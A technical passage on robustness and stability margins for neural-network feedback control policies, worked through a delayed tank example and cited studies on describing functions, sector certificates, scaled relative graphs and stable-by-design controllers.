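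The tank's period rises with amplitude, from 3.14 minutes for very small oscillations to 4 minutes when z swings by ±1.11. López Nieto (2020), in *Periodic orbits of delay equations with monotone feedback and even-odd symmetry*, proved that such an oscillation is stable if the period rises with amplitude at that point and unstable if it falls. The tank's oscillation is therefore stable and lasts indefinitely. The valve swings between −0.80 and 0.80 while the level moves by only ±0.11, so the loop could look healthy on a trend chart of the level alone.

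The usual remedy is to repeat the linearization on a grid of operating points that covers the set points and loads at which the plant will run. Choosing the spacing is difficult. Ren and Quan (2024) warn in *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* that margins from discrete points can be unreliable if the plant is more nonlinear than the engineer assumed. They add that random simulation may miss the worst case.

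An engineer can use the margin at one operating point to judge how far away the next may be. Between u = 0.8 and u = 0, the neuron's slope rises by a factor of 1/0.36, or 2.78. This exceeds the gain margin of 2.18 found at u = 0.8, so that margin does not cover u = 0. In general both gain and phase change from point to point, so the engineer should check the ratio of the new L to the old against the disk margin at each frequency, as for a measured plant. The test is valid if the two open loops have the same number of unstable poles. For the tank, the balanced disk at u = 0.8 covers every steady command from 0.56 to 0.90.

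*H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) applies a similar test to two linear controllers. It writes the turbine model as a ratio of two stable factors and measures how much both factors change between operating points. The controllers tolerate changes of up to 0.61 and 0.64 on this scale. Each controller passes the test over a large area of wind speeds and power levels, and the two areas overlap. An engineer can move or add linearization points until the areas leave no gaps. A neural-network policy's slopes also change between operating points, so the comparison has to use the whole of L.

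Even a fine grid can miss a narrow region where the network is steep. Slopes take much less computation than margins, so one can evaluate the Jacobian at thousands of points and then calculate full margins where it is largest. Alternatively, an optimizer can search for the worst margin.

If the grid reveals a bad region, the policy needs changing. *Gain Scheduling*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes a process loop whose valve has a strongly curved characteristic. With one fixed controller, the loop is either too slow or unstable. Passing the command through an approximate inverse of the valve's curve corrects this. In the tank, the curved element is the tanh, and replacing it with a straight line of slope 0.36, clipped at −1 and 1, gives the margins in the 1.6 row at every set point between −2 and 2.

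### Larger oscillations

A policy can also have good margins at its operating point and lose them as soon as the signals grow. Suppose that training produced a ReLU policy that reacts gently near the set point and firmly farther away:

u = 0.3z + 0.7 max(0, z − d) − 0.7 max(0, −z − d)

Its slope is 0.3 while z is within a distance d of zero, and 1 beyond that. At a set point of 0, the loop gain is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The gain margin is 1.57/0.6 = 2.62, the phase margin is 55.6° and the delay margin is 1.62 minutes, all larger than the tanh policy's margins at u = 0.8. But during a large oscillation, z is mostly in the region where the slope is 1. The loop gain there is 2, above the limit of 1.57.

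The describing function makes this estimate quantitative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) describes feeding a sine wave of amplitude A into the nonlinear element and dividing the amplitude of the output component at the same frequency by A. This ratio, N(A), acts as an amplitude-dependent gain. The approximation is good if the rest of the loop weakens the higher harmonics enough that the signal returning to the element is close to a sine wave.

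For a saturation with slope 1 up to d and a constant output beyond, the describing function for A > d is

N_sat(A) = (2/π) [arcsin(d/A) + (d/A)√(1 − d²/A²)]

The ReLU policy is the straight line u = z minus 0.7 times this saturation. According to Lund University's *Describing function analysis*, the describing functions of odd curves without memory add up in the same way as the curves, so

N(A) = 1 − 0.7 N_sat(A)

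For amplitudes below d, N is simply 0.3.

The rest of the tank loop is 2e^(−s)/s. Its phase is −180° at 1.57 radians per minute, where its gain is 4/π. An oscillation therefore keeps its size when (4/π)N(A) = 1, or N(A) = 0.785. This requires N_sat = 0.307, which gives d/A = 0.243 and A = 4.11d. N is lower for smaller oscillations, which die out, and higher for larger ones, which grow. At A = 2d, N is 0.574, so multiplying the gain by 0.785/0.574 = 1.37 is enough to sustain an oscillation of that size.

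The method is approximate, and the tank is a hard case for it because the integrator lets through a third of the third harmonic. Since the policy's curve is odd, Kaplan and Yorke's method provides an exact check. The last two columns of the table list the gain factor at which an oscillation of the given amplitude neither grows nor decays.

| Amplitude of z | N(A) | Gain factor, describing function | Gain factor, exact |
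|---|---|---|---|
| up to d | 0.30 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 1.5d | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| 2d | 0.57 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| 3d | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5d | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the gain unchanged, the exact borderline amplitude is 3.97d, compared with the predicted 4.11d. The describing function is a few percent too optimistic. The period falls as the amplitude rises, so by López Nieto's theorem the borderline oscillation is unstable. (The theorem assumes a smooth curve, so strictly it covers this policy with its corners slightly rounded.)

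In a real tank the valve's limits stop the growth. If d = 0.1 and the valve saturates at −1 and 1, level oscillations smaller than about ±0.04 die out, while larger ones grow to about ±0.14 and stay there. The same policy at the same set point can hold the level steady for months, then leave it oscillating indefinitely after one large disturbance. Kennedy and Stumpf prove that equations of this type can have at least two oscillations around a locally stable rest point, one of which lies between the two stable behaviours.

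The tanh policy behaves differently because its slope is steepest at the origin. *Bifurcations of periodic and antiperiodic orbits near an equilibrium* (2026) cites a result by Nussbaum that a family of oscillations branches off from rest when the gain reaches π/2. With tanh, these oscillations start at zero amplitude and grow with the gain, so an operator who slowly raises the gain sees a small oscillation first. There is no such warning with the ReLU policy, because its large oscillation already exists at gains well below the local limit.

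Describing functions are more accurate for some loops than for others. MIT OpenCourseWare's simulations agree well with the predictions for a plant with an integrator and two lags, which filters out harmonics much better than the tank does. In Lund University's example of a loop with friction, the predicted period is 17.3 seconds, but the simulated period is 22 seconds. Lund also warns that the method can predict oscillations that do not exist or miss real ones.

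Engineers should therefore use the describing function to find suspicious amplitudes and then simulate them. The simplest way is to repeat the gain and delay tests with increasingly large disturbances, up to the largest likely in operation, and report each limit with its disturbance. If the limit falls as the disturbance grows, the local margin is too optimistic. A policy with many inputs seldom has a usable formula for N(A), but engineers can inject a sine wave of a chosen amplitude and compute L numerically from the response. The disk-margin certificates of Junnarkar and colleagues, which the next section covers, account for the activation functions' nonlinearity instead of using a single slope.

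### Flat regions

As with saturated outputs, a policy on a flat part of its curve has large margins only because it barely responds to deviations. At a set point of 1.98, the tank's steady command is 0.99 and the loop gain is 0.04. The gain margin is 39 (32 dB), the phase margin is 87.7° and the delay margin is 38 minutes. After a disturbance, though, the deviation in z decays with a time constant of about 24 minutes, more than twice that of the uncontrolled process.

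A transient can push the policy much deeper into saturation than any steady state does. Suppose the tank is at 1.6 and an operator raises the set point to 2.2, which the tank cannot reach even with the valve fully open, then restores it an hour later. By then the integral has raised z to about 13.5, where the slope is below 10⁻¹⁰, and z falls by only 0.4 per minute. For nearly half an hour the valve stays almost fully open and the level stays close to 2, although the set point is back at 1.6. Control engineers call this integral windup. Liz and Röst's theorem guarantees that the loop returns to its operating point, but it does not bound how long this takes.

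With an unstable plant, saturation can make recovery impossible. For example, the plant dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −2x, clipped at −1 and 1, has no upper gain limit and a phase margin of 60° at x = 0. But once |x| exceeds 1, even the full command is too weak to bring the state back, so the region of attraction is only |x| < 1. No policy with the same command limits can enlarge this region.

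Engineers can avoid being misled by reading every margin alongside a measure of performance. The crossover frequency shows how fast the loop responds, and |S| at low frequencies shows how well it rejects slow disturbances. A large margin with a crossover far below the design value usually means that the policy is saturated or is operating in a flat region of a ReLU network. Stopping integration while the command is at its limit prevents most windup, but this logic then becomes part of the policy and has to be included in the simulation.

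### Policies that nearly switch

Very steep policies cause the opposite error. They behave almost like a switch, and a linear analysis rejects them even when the actual result is a small, bounded oscillation.

Without its process delay, the tank under the policy u = tanh(100z) has a loop gain of 200, so the delay margin is 1.57/200 minutes, or about half a second. Adding a delay of 6 seconds, more than ten times the margin, makes the loop unstable, but z can't grow without bound because the valve can only move between −1 and 1. Instead, z drifts past zero for 6 seconds before the valve reverses, and the level oscillates by ±0.02 with a period of 24 seconds.

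A Lund University analysis uses the same structure, an integrator with a delay L and an ideal switch, to model how a mobile phone controls its transmission power. If the measured power changes at a rate c, the oscillation has an exact amplitude of cL and a period of 4L. The describing function gives the right period but an amplitude of 8cL/π², about 19% too low. Since the amplitude is proportional to the delay, a short delay causes only a small oscillation.

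For such a policy, the amplitude and period of the oscillation are more useful than the margin. An engineer can find them by simulating the loop with a realistic delay, then check whether the equipment can tolerate the oscillation. An electric heater could probably switch every 12 seconds for years, but a control valve that made a full stroke that often would soon wear out. The delay at which the oscillation becomes unacceptable then replaces the delay margin.

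The oscillation is sure to stay bounded only if the plant is stable. For the unstable plant above under an ideal switch with a delay θ, the state overshoots to e^θ − 1 before the command reverses. The state is recoverable only below 1, so it escapes if θ exceeds 0.69 time units. This analysis suits networks that imitate time-optimal control, because time-optimal commands typically jump between their limits.

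### Changes that move the operating point

A gain change can move the operating point, and the loop can then become unstable before the change reaches the margin computed at the original point. This happened in the earlier test that applied the gain to the tank's whole command.

A change in load can do the same without altering the gain or delay of anything in the loop. Suppose an extra inflow acts on the tank like an additional valve opening of b. The integral action holds the level at 1.6 by reducing the command to 0.8 − b. If b exceeds 0.34, the command drops below 0.46 and the loop becomes unstable. The loop starts to oscillate, but the average level stays exactly at its set point, so the cause can't be found from the tracking error.

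Some changes, such as a loss of more than 20% of the valve's capacity, remove the operating point. Feedback with excellent margins at the old point will then drive the valve to its limit and keep it there.

Ren and Quan avoid the difficulty because the systems they consider have a rest point at zero, where the command is also zero. Multiplying the command by any factor therefore leaves the rest point in place. Their gain and delay margins also require the state to settle from any starting point, a much stronger condition than local stability. Most process loops need a non-zero command to hold their level or temperature, so scaling the command can move their rest point.

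For those loops, the engineer should solve for the steady state again at every trial value of the gain or load, then linearize there. Starting each search from the previous solution makes this quick and shows where the steady state ceases to exist. This gives a second set of limits to report alongside the conventional ones. The grid of operating points should include loads as well as set points.

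### Fast transitions

Suppose that every point on a fine grid is stable with good margins. The loop can still become unstable while it moves between them.

Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, recall a two-state linear system whose matrix changes with time while its eigenvalues stay fixed. With the system's parameter set to 1.5, the eigenvalues have a real part of −0.25, so the state would decay if the matrix stopped changing at any moment. While the matrix keeps changing, however, one solution grows like e^(0.5t). They explain that a stable system can amplify some starting states for a while before they decay, and if the system changes at the right moments, the state is always being amplified.

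Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce a control example in which the plant is a lightly damped resonance whose stiffness depends on a parameter between −1 and 1. The controller adapts to the parameter so that the loop transfer function is the same at every fixed value, with good robustness margins. But when the parameter varies as cos 2t, the loop is unstable. The parameter is then varying at about twice the plant's natural frequency, and a periodic change in stiffness feeds energy into an oscillation most easily at twice the natural frequency.

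Shamma and Athans also prove how slow is slow enough. Suppose that at every frozen moment the state decays at least as fast as m e^(−λt), where m ≥ 1 measures the temporary amplification. The moving system is then stable, with a decay rate of at least η, if its matrix changes no faster than

(λ − η)² / (4 m ln m)

per unit of time. With λ = 0.5, m = 3 and η close to zero, the limit is about 0.019. The matrix may change by any total amount, provided that it does so slowly. If m = 1, there is no amplification and the speed doesn't matter. The bound is cautious, since real changes rarely coincide with every phase of amplification.

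The slopes of a neural-network policy change with its measurements, so each manoeuvre is a transition of this kind. The simulated quadrotor manoeuvres described earlier are consistent with this, since they failed at little more than half the delay margin calculated at hover.

If a policy keeps learning during operation, margins computed from one snapshot of it may also be out of date seconds later. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) studied a flight controller that updates its weights in flight, using simulations close to the stall. Over short intervals, the network acted almost like a linear controller, but its slopes kept shifting, which they compare to an extreme form of gain scheduling. Weight changes of less than 10% of the largest weight were enough to alter the control law. During the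 stall and recovery, the law also became slightly nonlinear.

Moving quickly between operating points is sometimes harmless or even helpful. A set-point change from −1.6 to 1.6 moves the tank through its unstable range, where a small oscillation takes nearly 4 minutes to double. If the tank crosses that range in a few minutes, the oscillation hardly grows before the tank is stable again.

Engineers limit how fast the set point can move and simulate the fastest transitions that remain, with gain and delay added. NASA did this over a whole ascent in its rocket tests. Engineers can also compute the Jacobian along a recorded transition and check how much it changes within one response time of the loop. If it hardly changes, the frozen margins probably describe the loop reasonably well.

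### An inaccurate plant model

All the failures so far would appear in a good enough simulation, but an error in the plant model would not.

Xu and Tran tested this with their pendulum on a cart. They trained one policy on a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and another on a linear model that leaves out friction and the rotational energy of the moving parts. Both policies had the same network architecture, reward and training algorithm, and both balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy trained on the linear model also balanced it in the detailed model, with nearly the same motion, although the cart went slightly past its limit of 0.2 metres from the centre.

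On the physical pendulum, the policy from the linear model failed in three of five undisturbed runs. In one the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, in another the cart left the track after about 4 seconds, and in the third the cart drifted off after almost 30. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly and never settled. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14°.

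They then estimated regions of attraction by simulation. A starting state counted as a success if the cart stayed within its limit throughout a 40-second run and the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second. They began with 5,000 random states and then sampled around the successes, which gave 80,979 states in total.

| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts |
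|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

These percentages rank the three loops but do not measure the sizes of the regions, because the sampling was denser near earlier successes. The track limit also makes the criterion stricter than attraction alone. Even so, the first policy lost about two fifths of its successful starts when the model changed, which a comparison of single trajectories had not shown.

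Xu and Tran suspect friction on the cart, to which this policy's loop was more sensitive than the other's. Their parameter values support this. The linear model omits friction of 5.4 newton-seconds per metre and keeps the motor's electrical damping, calculated at 7.7, so it lacks about 40% of the cart's damping. But friction at its estimated value cannot be the whole explanation, because the same policy balanced the detailed model, which includes it. The real friction may differ from the estimate, or the equipment may have delays, noise or sticking that neither model includes. Too little delay margin could explain the constant shaking, but Xu and Tran did not calculate margins, so this is a guess.

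Margins are best computed on the most detailed model available, even if the policy was trained on a simpler one. They should also be computed on the simpler model, because a large difference shows that they depend on something it omits. Varying the most uncertain parameters, such as friction, shows how much each could reduce the margin. Measuring L on the real equipment, where that is safe, is better still, because the measurement includes delays and lags missing from the models.

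## Margins that hold for the nonlinear policy itself

Engineers can cover large signals as well as small ones by proving stability for a family of curves that contains the policy, rather than replacing the policy with its slope at one point. The proof then holds for the trained network itself, but the family usually also contains curves that behave much worse than the policy. The certified margin is therefore smaller than the true one, often by a lot.

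### From slopes to sectors

In the linear disk margin, a complex number δ smaller than α changes the loop's gain and phase. Junnarkar and colleagues replace δ with Δ, which can be any dynamic element whose energy gain is below α. The energy of a signal is the integral of its square, and an element's energy gain is the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to input energy. If the policy computes the command ũ, the plant receives u, where

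- p = ũ + ½(1 + σ)q
- u = p + ½(1 − σ)q
- q = Δ(p)

If Δ multiplies by a constant δ, these equations reduce to the factor f of the linear theory. But Δ may also have memory, vary with time or be nonlinear, so it can represent an actuator that gradually loses strength or a valve that responds less to large commands than to small ones.

The activation functions need a similar step. The output w of a tanh or ReLU neuron always lies between zero and its input v, so its graph lies in the sector between the lines of slope 0 and slope 1, which means w(v − w) ≥ 0. The proof uses only this inequality, so its result holds for every activation function whose graph lies in the sector.

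### The matrix-inequality test

Let x contain the states of the plant and the policy. The test looks for a function V = xᵀXx, with X a positive definite matrix, that can't grow along any trajectory. It also looks for weights λ and λᵢ, none of them negative, such that

dV/dt + λ(α²p² − q²) + 2 Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for all values of x, q and w. Each neuron's term is never negative, and neither is the integral of α²p² − q² from the start of the run to any later time, because Δ has an energy gain below α. Integrating the inequality therefore shows that V never exceeds its initial value. If the inequality is strict, the state also returns to zero from every start.

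The left side is quadratic in x, q and w, so a computer can check it as a condition on one matrix. With η for the stacked outputs (q, w) and ζ for the stacked inputs (p, v), the loop has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bη and ζ = Cx + Dη. The condition is

[AᵀX + XA, XB; BᵀX, 0] + [C, D; 0, I]ᵀ M [C, D; 0, I] ⪯ 0

where semicolons separate rows, M contains α² and the weights, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

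The engineer supplies the plant's matrices, the network's weights, the skew σ and a trial value of α. A solver for semidefinite programs (optimization problems with matrix conditions like this one) either returns X and the condition's weights, which together form the certificate, or reports that none exist. The loop may still be stable if the solver finds no certificate.

A certificate for one α also covers every smaller α, so bisection finds the largest value that passes. With σ = 0, ten trials shrink the search interval from [0, 2] to a width of about 0.002. The result is a lower bound on the true margin. The linear disk margin at the operating point is an upper bound, so a small gap between the two means the certified margin is close to the true one.

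The sector includes a neuron whose output never changes, so the loop has to be stable even with every neuron switched off. If the plant is unstable, the policy therefore needs a linear path, alongside its neurons, that stabilizes the plant by itself. A pure delay needs separate treatment, as in the eigenvalue test.

### What the sector costs in the tank

The tank loop is linear apart from its neuron, and the linear part has the transfer function G(s) = 2e^(−s)/s. With one neuron and no perturbation, the matrix test reduces to the circle criterion, a classical test for a loop with one linear part and one nonlinear function. For a sector from 0 to b, the criterion requires the real part of G(iω) to stay above −1/b at every frequency.

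The real part of G here is −2 sin(ω)/ω. It approaches its lower bound of −2 at low frequencies, so the criterion certifies slopes up to b = 0.5. With a linear policy, the loop would stay stable up to a slope of 0.785. The certified range is more than a third smaller because the criterion must hold for every curve in the sector, including curves that change with time. For a tanh curve, the theorem by Liz and Röst in the previous section guarantees convergence from every state up to a slope of 0.75 at the operating point.

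Strictly, the lower edge of this sector can't be zero. A policy with zero slope would leave the integrator without feedback, and z would stay wherever a disturbance had put it. The sector must therefore start at some a > 0, and the condition becomes

ω² − 2(a + b) ω sin ω + 4ab > 0 at every frequency.

When a is barely above zero, the limit on b is still 0.5. The limit rises to 0.65 for a = 0.1 and to 0.72 for a = 0.3, because raising a narrows the sector, which then contains fewer curves that destabilize the loop.

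The tank's policy does not pass the sector test over its full range. The test depends on the slope of the straight line from the operating point to each other point on the policy's curve. At u = 0.8 the steepest of these lines has a slope of 0.79, just above the linear limit, so the sector contains an unstable loop. No test that uses only the sector can certify this policy for all signals, even though the loop returns to the operating point from every state.

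A certificate for a limited range of z is still possible. The last column of the table gives the largest factor by which the gain around the operating point can rise.

| Largest deviation of z | Sector | Certified gain factor |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0.36 | 2.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.53 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.17 to 0.70 | none |

The true limit for convergence from every state is at least 2.08. The certified factors also hold only while z stays within the stated range, so the engineer has to find a set of starting states that keep z in that range. For a model with finitely many states, this set can be a region where V is below a fixed value.

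### Training with a certified disk margin

Junnarkar and colleagues used the matrix test during training. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning step.
2. Test whether the new policy has the required disk margin. If it does, keep it.
3. If it does not, replace it with a nearby policy that does.

The third step is a projection, which is difficult because the inequality multiplies the policy's parameters by the unknown matrix X, and a solver can't reliably find the best combination of the two. The researchers therefore change variables so that the condition becomes linear in everything except λ, the weight on the perturbation, which they hold fixed during the projection. λ can still change over the course of training because the second step searches for a new value each time.

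One test of the method used a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod one metre long. The policy measured only the position of the rod's tip and applied a force to the cart. The reward at each of 2,000 time steps was higher when the state was close to zero and the force was small, and the maximum total was 4,000. The required disk margin was α = 0.353 with σ = 0, which guarantees tolerance of gain changes of 3 dB or phase changes of 20°. A 6 dB requirement would need an α about twice as large.

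| Policy | Certified margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, two layers of 19 neurons | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent network, 16 neurons | none | about 3,000 |
| Recurrent network, 16 neurons | α = 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller | α = 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The rewards are averages over three training runs. With the same guaranteed margin, the network's reward was 1.5 times the linear controller's, so the nonlinearity was useful even under the constraint. The reward was still a quarter lower than without the margin requirement. Some of that loss may be due to robustness itself, and some may come from excluding policies that had the margin but that the test could not certify. The paper does not compute margins for the unconstrained networks, so it is unclear how fragile they were.

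The certificate does not apply to the simulated plant. The researchers computed it on a rigid model, in which the cart and rod are a single mass, but trained the policy on a flexible one. The certificate would cover the flexible plant only if the ratio of the flexible response to the rigid one stayed inside the disk at every frequency. With the masses in the paper, this ratio approaches −0.13 at high frequencies, while the disk's real values run from 0.70 to 1.43. The loop may well be stable anyway, since its gain is probably small at those frequencies, but the proof does not show this. The simulation also clipped the force at 20 newtons. The disk covers this clipping for commands up to about 28 newtons, where the plant receives 70% of the commanded force.

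The certified networks have no biases, so a zero measurement always produces a zero command and the equilibrium can't move. The tank needs a steady command, and a network that supplies one will normally have biases. An engineer can still apply the test by measuring every signal as a deviation from the operating point. The slope of tanh or ReLU stays between 0 and 1, so the shifted activation functions lie in the same sector. The perturbation must then also act on the deviation, as in the simulation tests.

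### Passivity and energy-gain margins

Ren and Quan mention gain, sector and disk margins among the existing definitions for nonlinear systems. A loop has a sector margin from a to b if it returns to equilibrium from every state when any memoryless curve in that sector is inserted at the command. For example, if the tank had a linear policy of slope 0.36, the circle criterion would guarantee a sector margin from just above 0 to 1.39.

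The disk margin in this literature comes from passivity theory and differs from the α of the earlier sections. A system with input u and output y is passive if the power supplied, uy, is never less than the rate at which its stored energy rises. A nonlinear loop has a disk margin of ½ if it tolerates, at the command, any stable dynamic element that would still be passive after slightly more than half its input is subtracted from its output. For linear elements, this means that the real part of f exceeds ½. That region includes every gain above ½ and every phase change below 60°, which are the guaranteed margins of the linear quadratic regulator. Nonlinear optimal controllers can have the same margin, but the proof requires an exact plant model, a measured state and a suitable cost function. A trained network only approximates such a controller, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

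Hodel, Whorton and Zhu, in *Stability Metrics for Simulation and Flight-Software Assessment and Monitoring of Adaptive Control*, propose two margins that a flight computer could monitor:

- The passivity margin is the excess of supplied power over the rise in stored energy. It corresponds to the phase margin, because two strictly passive linear systems in series have a positive phase margin.
- The energy-gain margin is the distance of the loop's energy gain from 1. It corresponds to the gain margin. The small-gain theorem, on which it rests, guarantees stability if the energy gains of the two halves of the loop multiply to less than 1.

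They wanted these metrics because margins computed at frozen moments can miss an instability, as in the fast transitions of the previous section. Such margins can also indicate an instability that does not occur. For example, an upright pendulum on a base vibrating 3,000 times a minute stays up, although half of the frozen models they checked were unstable.

As Hodel and colleagues note, the small-gain theorem is too restrictive for most control loops because it rules out high gain at low frequencies, which feedback needs for accuracy. It can't certify the tank because an integrator has infinite energy gain. A passivity argument can certify the tank if the controller curve's excess of passivity is larger than the linear part's shortage. The shortage is 2, because the real part of the linear part's frequency response extends down to −2. A curve in the sector from 0 to b has an excess of 1/b,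 which is larger than 2 when b is below 0.5, the same limit the circle criterion gives.

Ren and Quan define their energy-gain margins in terms of the state. The gain margin is the largest γ such that the state has finite energy from any initial state when the command changes by any fraction up to γ. The delay margin has the same form. Calculating these margins requires the plant's nonlinear terms, a measured state and a controller with one part that handles the linear dynamics and another that compensates for the nonlinearity. These two parts form a loop only when there is a perturbation, and Ren and Quan apply the small-gain theorem to that loop.

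In the first example, the linear margins were infinite. The new method gave a gain margin of 0.43 and a delay margin of 0.22 time units by calculation, and 0.45 and 0.20 from simulated frequency sweeps. Simulations at the sweep values still settled, so the true limits may be larger. In another example, a linear regulator on a strongly nonlinear plant also had infinite margins at the origin. It brought the state back from (3, 3), but the state diverged from (4, 4), so the linear margins were no substitute for nonlinear ones. An ordinary trained network lacks the two-part structure this method requires, so the method does not apply to it directly.

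### Graphical tests for pairs of trajectories

A Nyquist plot needs a transfer function, but Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021), in *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, draw a similar plot for nonlinear systems, called the scaled relative graph. For each pair of inputs, they divide the size of the difference between the outputs by the size of the difference between the inputs to get a gain, and they take the angle between the two difference signals as a phase. Each gain and phase give a point in the complex plane and its mirror image across the real axis, and the graph is the set of all these points.

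For a linear system, the scaled relative graph is the Nyquist curve with a region filled in around it. For a memoryless curve with slopes between a and b, the graph lies inside a disk that crosses the real axis at a and b. The closed loop is stable if the loop operator is stable and its graph stays away from −1 as the loop gain is reduced from its full value to zero. The shortest distance from the graph to −1 is then a margin, and its reciprocal bounds how much the loop can magnify the difference between two inputs. For a linear loop, the corresponding quantities are the modulus margin and the peak of |S|. When the loop has two separate parts, the margin is the distance between their graphs. Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2022) call this distance an incremental disc margin in *Loop Shaping with Scaled Relative Graphs*.

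Comparing every pair of trajectories gives a guarantee that is stronger and does not depend on one operating point, but is harder to obtain. In the tank example, the sector test comfortably certified the policy for z within 0.5 of its steady value. The incremental test uses the slopes of the curve itself, which run from 0.15 to 0.71 over that range. With a lower edge of 0.15, the upper edge can be at most 0.67, so the policy fails this test.

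The graphs also discard some information. Chaffey and colleagues point out that treating a delay and the lag 1/(s + 1) as separate systems gives no guarantee that their feedback loop is stable, although Nyquist's criterion proves that it is. Combining the linear parts before drawing the graph avoids this loss. Their 2021 theorem also assumes a stable open loop, so it does not cover the tank's integrator. Two later papers, *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) and *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026), extend the approach to unbounded systems, which include integrators.

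### Larger networks

The matrix in the full test has rows for every neuron, so the test becomes impractical for deep networks. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) splits the test into two parts. One part summarizes the earlier layers with a bound on how much they can amplify differences in their input. The other part checks the plant together with the last two layers, so its size does not depend on the network's depth. A search alternates between the two parts to tighten the result.

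The comparison used upper bounds on how much the loop amplifies the difference between two disturbance signals, so lower values are better. The networks had 50 neurons per layer, and the plant had one state.

| Method | 20 layers | 80 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix test | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Split test, tightest version | 6.51 | 6.49 | out of memory |
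| Split test, a faster version | 7.75 | 7.25 | 6.92 |
| Small gain, with the same faster layer bound | 9.28 | 8.46 | 7.61 |

Every method ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. The split test is nearly as accurate as the full test on networks that the full test can handle, and it still does better than the small-gain theorem on much deeper ones.

The method requires a discrete-time linear model of the plant and a description of its uncertainty. The network can have biases because the analysis compares trajectories with each other and does not require a known equilibrium. However, this comparison gives a weaker conclusion about where the trajectories go. Wang and colleagues prove that the trajectories approach one another, but give an example with a time-varying perturbation in which they never settle at a fixed point.

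In a more realistic example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrected a linear controller for docking a 12 kg spacecraft. Each of the two thrust channels could have an independent gain error of up to 5%. The full test bounded the amplification of thrust disturbances at 1.15, the split test at 1.23 and the small-gain theorem at 1.79. A 5% error is small for a stability margin, and the paper does not compute the largest error the loop tolerates. Repeating the test with larger errors until it failed would give a certified multi-loop gain margin.

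### Policies that are stable by design

A designer can choose a network structure in which every setting of the weights gives a stable loop, instead of testing each policy. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an observer, which predicts the next measurement from a plant model, and a base controller that already stabilizes the plant. A trainable network receives only the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's command. This network must be stable, so the paper uses a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which is stable for any weights. The complete policy is called a Youla-REN, after a classical way of describing all stabilizing linear controllers. Ordinary gradient methods can train it without a projection step.

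The reason it works is easiest to see for a linear plant. The plant and the observer receive the same command u, which cancels when one subtracts their equations. Without disturbances, the observer's error x̃ obeys

x̃(k+1) = (A − LC) x̃(k)

where A and C are the plant's matrices and L is the observer gain. The network's output has no effect on the error that it receives, so adding the network creates no new feedback loop. For linear plants the structure is also complete: it contains every controller for which trajectories converge to one another and respond smoothly to disturbances. The same is true for nonlinear plants with a perfectly measured state. Within these classes the design is not conservative at all.

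For nonlinear plants with partial measurements, the guarantee is weaker. Barbara and colleagues give a one-state example in which the base loop, the observer and the network all behave well, but two runs from different starting states never converge under a constant disturbance. The trajectories stay within a bounded distance of each other, and the distance depends on the size of the disturbance.

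Stability by design is still not a margin, because the cancellation requires an accurate model. If the real plant multiplies the command by m while the observer assumes a factor of 1, the error equation becomes

x̃(k+1) = (A − LC) x̃(k) + (m − 1)Bu(k)

and the network's output now affects its own input. Nothing in the basic design limits the gain of this new loop.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Youla-REN policies on Doyle's fragile plant, with cost and noise weights of 1,000. The policies stayed stable throughout training and came close to the optimal cost. When the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on the measurements, some policies looked stable over the 100-second training runs but diverged in longer ones. By Doyle's formula, a gain increase of just 0.1% destabilizes the optimal controller for these weights. The Youla-REN policies nearly match that controller's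 cost, so they are probably fragile too, though the researchers did not compute their margins.

One method handles model errors by limiting the network's gain. It estimates the gain from the network's output to the prediction error over the whole range of plants, then keeps the network's own gain below the reciprocal of that estimate. This again applies the small-gain theorem, which is less restrictive here because the prediction error depends only weakly on the network's output when the model is nearly right. A frequency filter reduces the conservatism further by allowing the network more gain at frequencies where the plant can tolerate it.

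With this limit, they trained a policy to balance a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. It remained stable over the whole range and performed about as well as a time-invariant linear optimal controller designed for each exact mass. A standard recurrent network added to the same base controller did well for most masses but became unstable for the lightest poles. When they applied the gain limit to a network that acted directly on the measurements, performance fell sharply. The measurements respond much more strongly to the network's output, so the limit had to be far tighter.
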